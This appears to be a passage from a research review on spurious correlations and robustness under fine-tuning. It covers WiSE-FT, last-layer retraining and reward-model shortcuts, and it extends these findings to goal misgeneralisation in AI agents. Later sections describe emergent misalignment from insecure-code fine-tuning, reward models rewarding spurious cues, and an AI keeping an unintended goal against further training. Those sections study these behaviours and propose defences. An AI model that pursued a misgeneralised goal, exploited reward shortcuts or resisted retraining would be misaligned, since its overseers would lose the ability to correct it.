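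The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that pretraining helps by showing the same animals in many environments. Photographs of objects helped as much as photographs of animals, and only about 1% of the ImageNet images that experts had checked contained both. Even fractals, which show no animals, gave some benefit. The viewpoint invariance that Miller and colleagues proposed might explain why photographs of objects help, but it cannot explain why fractals do, because they involve no cameras.

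Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that more diversity stops helping once a dataset has enough of it. They tested a narrow range, since even their least varied subset of ImageNet had four subclasses in every class, but their preliminary results for web data also support this. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million images from YFCC, 15 million from LAION or OpenAI's 400 million all lay on the same line as ImageNet-pretrained networks after fine-tuning. So on this task, pretraining on web data gave no more effective robustness after fine-tuning than pretraining on ImageNet did. This may not hold for other tasks, such as FMoW, where pretraining produced no separate line.

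### Robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. It rose and then declined in networks pretrained on large image collections. By the end of fine-tuning, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random weights never had much.

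Accuracy on the shifted tests kept rising while effective robustness fell, so the models were becoming more like ordinary ImageNet models rather than simply getting worse at unfamiliar images. At its peak, the best model correctly classified 237, or about a tenth, of the ImageNet pictures that every standard model in the comparison got wrong.

Andreassen and colleagues found higher peaks with larger and more diverse pretraining sets. But the three sets they compared differ in both size and diversity, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. When they took random fractions of a single set, the peak rose with the number of images and then levelled off.

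The researchers tested whether forgetting explains the decline in effective robustness, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, ImageNet accuracy was 63% after fine-tuning, but effective robustness was no higher than without the added pictures. A network can therefore keep most of what it learned in pretraining and still lose the robustness that came with it. Developers of language models also mix pretraining text into later training, though *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* cites an example, OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, in which the purpose was to prevent losses of capability rather than of robustness.

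Ramanujan and colleagues looked for this decline on iWildCam and found no trend during fine-tuning. For CLIP on ImageNet, however, fine-tuning can lower even raw accuracy under shift. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) trained a new linear classifier on a large CLIP model's features. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on five shifted tests fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. Among those tests, accuracy rose by almost six points on ImageNetV2 and fell by nearly five on ImageNet-R.

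Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the original model, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Averaging works here because the two models share most of their training, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. On the ImageNet distribution-shift tests, WiSE-FT with $\alpha=0.5$ beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points without lowering accuracy on ImageNet itself. On six other shifts, it improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on the original test by at most 0.3 points.

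A linear example suggests why weight averaging can help and what limits it. Suppose both models give shape a weight of 2, while the weight on background is 0.5 in the original model and 2.5 in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model follows the background whenever the two cues conflict. The averaged model gives background a weight of 1.5, so it follows shape in those cases but still uses the background. If fine-tuning had raised the background weight to 4.5, the average would be 2.5 and the model would still follow the background. In this sense, weight averaging is another case of the averaging explanation, with two stages of training in place of two sources. It also does not help against a bias that the original model shares.

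*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports a case in speech recognition where moving back towards the original model only increased the error rate on the main held-out test. That comparison did not use the paper's separate out-of-distribution test, so the result is better evidence about accuracy on the target task than about robustness. Other methods use the pretrained model as an anchor during fine-tuning. According to the review in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026), some limit how far each layer can move, and one, FLYP, keeps using a loss like the one in pretraining.

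### Having a feature and using it

A model that relies on the background to classify an animal may still be able to recognise the animal itself. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a dataset of artificial pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They trained a network on a version in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group of test pictures, those with mismatched backgrounds, was 38.4%. When they replaced every background with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, almost as high as one trained on birds without backgrounds.

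The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore left the rest of the network unchanged and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common. They call this method deep feature reweighting and also used it on three other datasets.

| Dataset and spurious cue | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Average: before | Average: after |
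|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, relations between sentences: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments: mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it reflects the mix of groups in the training data, where the cues are helpful.

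All the networks in the table were pretrained, on ImageNet or on books and Wikipedia. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much pretraining contributed. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, whose features were never trained on Waterbirds, gave 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before retraining the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 94% from a pretrained start and 56% from a random one. On CelebA the difference was much smaller, 88% with pretraining and 86% without.

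Pretraining can supply the invariant feature, though for Waterbirds this may be due to coverage, since ImageNet contains many pictures of birds. Pretraining does not determine how much weight the feature receives in the new task. Izmailov and colleagues also examined group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 69% with ordinary training to 91%, but after they retrained the last layer of both models, the two did equally well. Most of group DRO's advantage had therefore come from better weights in the last layer, not from better features.

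The same distinction applies to Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma classifier. A representation that contains both the lesion's shape and its redness is not invariant but can still be useful, and the labels used in the next stage determine which feature the classifier relies on.

Retraining only the last layer has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The network followed shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining the last layer on images without reliable texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Last-layer retraining also needs a dataset in which someone has already broken the correlation between the spurious feature and the class. Someone therefore still has to identify the spurious feature, though for far fewer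 examples than IRM requires.

### From features to goals

The same difficulty arises when a system learns what to pursue as well as what to recognise. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation as a case where an agent keeps its capabilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong objective.

A robot might be rewarded for delivering parcels to the reception desk in buildings where the desk is always beside the main entrance. Taking parcels to reception and taking them to the entrance would then earn the same reward. In a new building with reception on the second floor, the robot may open doors and avoid people as skilfully as before but leave every parcel at the entrance, whereas a robot that had merely become incompetent would get lost.

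*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the objectives diverge on other distributions, training may produce an agent that optimises $\tilde U$ there. Similarly, in the earlier example, shape and colour fitted the pooled data equally well. Training in more buildings helps only if reception is in a different place in some of them.

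The lemma implies only that training may go wrong, which is compatible with an optimistic argument about pretraining. Web data mentions reception desks in thousands of contexts, and honesty in many more. A model pretrained on this data already has both concepts, so the reward only has to select one rather than create it. "Reception" might also be a more natural target for the model than "the area beside the entrance".

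The argument against relying on this is that the reward or preference data come from far fewer contexts than the concepts do. A few companies may collect the preferences, under one set of instructions, about answers from a few models. The model could also learn any regularity in that process as a goal, and it probably already has concepts for many of these regularities from pretraining, such as the length of an answer or whether it would please a hurried reader.

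A calculation with two candidate goals shows when the starting point can determine which one is learned. Suppose pretraining favours the intended goal over a rival by odds of 20 to 1. Ten thousand training examples on which the goals agree leave the odds unchanged, so pretraining decides between them. Suppose the training data also include examples on which the goals conflict and the annotator has mistakenly rewarded the rival. If each goal assigns 90% probability to the label it favours, every such example divides the odds by 9, and two reduce them to about 1 to 4. Networks do not carry out this calculation, but it has the same structure as the logistic regression result, where the starting weights matter only in directions that the fine-tuning data do not determine.

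### Reward models that ignore the picture

Reward models allow a partial test of this argument. A reward model learns to score answers by training on pairs in which one answer is marked as better. Developers then train a second model to produce answers that score highly, so if the reward model gives higher scores for a spurious feature, the second model is trained to produce that feature.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models for questions about images. They started from InternVL2-8B, a pretrained model that can already interpret images, and trained it on each of three preference datasets in turn. All three datasets reward faithful and helpful answers, but their makers produced the answers and judgements in different ways, so each dataset is a separate environment.

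The reward models chose the better answer in an average of 91.4% of new pairs from the dataset each had trained on, and in 68.1% of pairs from the other two datasets. Guessing would give 50%. One model scored 100% on its own dataset and 47.8% on another.

Li and colleagues then removed the pictures. Models trained and tested on text alone were only 1.2 points less accurate on their own datasets, even though the task was to judge answers about a picture. Models trained with the pictures lost 2.8 points when tested without them. So the models could interpret pictures from the start, but they could do almost as well on the preference data without using that ability.

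One such shortcut comes from how POVID, one of the datasets, was built. Its bad answers are good answers with false details inserted, and the insertions often describe things nobody asked about. A reward model can therefore identify the bad answer by its irrelevant description. Length is another cue, but its relation to quality reverses between datasets. The better answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. An equal mixture of the two would bring the rate to 49.7% and make length almost useless as a cue. But text-only models stayed accurate on their own datasets even when Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs for length, so the text must contain other cues that nobody has listed.

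To estimate how much the shortcuts matter, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model got the answer right. The ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may simply be harder or badly labelled, so this figure probably overstates the effect.

Their remedy gives more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model judges wrongly, since the picture is likely to matter for those pairs. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Like Zheng and colleagues with their scrambled comments, the researchers had to assume what is spurious, because some properties of the text, such as whether it answers the question, are legitimate reasons to prefer an answer.

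These results count against the strong form of the optimistic argument, that a model with the right concepts will adopt the right objective from any reasonable preference data. They do not measure how much pretraining helped, because Li and colleagues did not compare models with broader and narrower pretraining. The experiment also concerns a reward model, which provides the signal that would select an agent with a goal but is not itself such an agent.

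### Using the pretrained model's expectations

The variety of the web might be more useful if fine-tuning used it directly. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to do this. One of the cases they study is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In their account, every training example combines the task of writing insecure code with the character of someone who hides malicious intent, and the model learns both. When earlier researchers presented the same code as educational material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

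Their central assumption is that "spurious means surprising". In pretraining text, writing code and having malicious intent are nearly independent, so a dataset that always combines them should produce unusually large updates to the model. The updates for malicious intent should also push in the same direction on every example, while those for the task spread over many directions, because insecure code includes many kinds of flaw. The method, GRASP, has three steps:

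1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$.
2. Find the strongest single component of each change, given by its top singular vectors $u$ and $v$.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, this time removing that component from every gradient $g$:

$$g\ \leftarrow\ g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

The original model keeps whatever it had already learned along this direction. GRASP only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it.

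A theorem gives a lower bound on how well the second step works. Let $m$ be the strength of the average task update relative to the spurious one, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. With enough examples, the overlap between the direction it finds and the spurious one (1 if they coincide) is at least about $1-2m/\sqrt r$. If $m=0.2$ and $r=25$, this is 0.92. If $m=2.5$ with the same $r$, the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

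On a 32-billion-parameter coding model, ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% after incoherent answers were removed. GRASP reduced both figures to zero, while performance on the insecure-code task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. Another experiment used a small model fine-tuned on financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the posts leaned to the right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, but with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The financial advice was better with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning, but still much worse than the original model's.

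GRASP is one way to use pretraining in place of environment labels. The pretrained model's expectations reflect which things occurred together across the web, so GRASP treats a correlation that departs from them as peculiar to the new dataset. *PriFT* (2026) uses pretrained expectations more simply, by giving less training signal to tokens to which the original model assigns low probability. This keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the original, but PriFT does not specifically aim to remove spurious features.

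But surprise is an imperfect test. If nearly all web pictures of an animal show grass, a fine-tuning set with the same bias will not be surprising, so the method has no basis for removing the bias. Developers also sometimes fine-tune a model to get behaviour that would be surprising given web data, such as declining a request that people online usually grant. If that behaviour dominates the updates, GRASP would suppress it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly satisfy their assumptions, and they recommend that developers inspect the direction GRASP finds before removing it. They also held pretraining fixed, so their experiments do not test whether a more varied corpus would provide a better baseline for judging surprise.

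### Does broader pretraining change the goal?

Direct evidence on this question is thin. The closest experiment from 2026 is *Alignment Pretraining*, which changed how the pretraining text portrays AI systems. Models pretrained on more favourable text did better on measures of misalignment, and kept a substantial advantage after the later training meant to make models helpful and safe. Pretraining text can thus affect a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. But the experiment varied the content of the text about AI, not the number or variety of sources. The paper leaves to future work whether such pretraining makes a model less likely to acquire an unintended goal early in fine-tuning and then protect it from further training.

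A direct test would be to pretrain several models on equal amounts of text, drawn from few kinds of source for some models and many for others, then fine-tune them all with a reward that two goals satisfy equally well. Testing the models in situations where the goals conflict would show which goal each had learned. The fine-tuning data would also need to vary, from fully ambiguous sets to sets with a small share of examples that favour the wrong goal. If the results on images carry over, broader pretraining should help most when the reward is ambiguous and least when it is biased.
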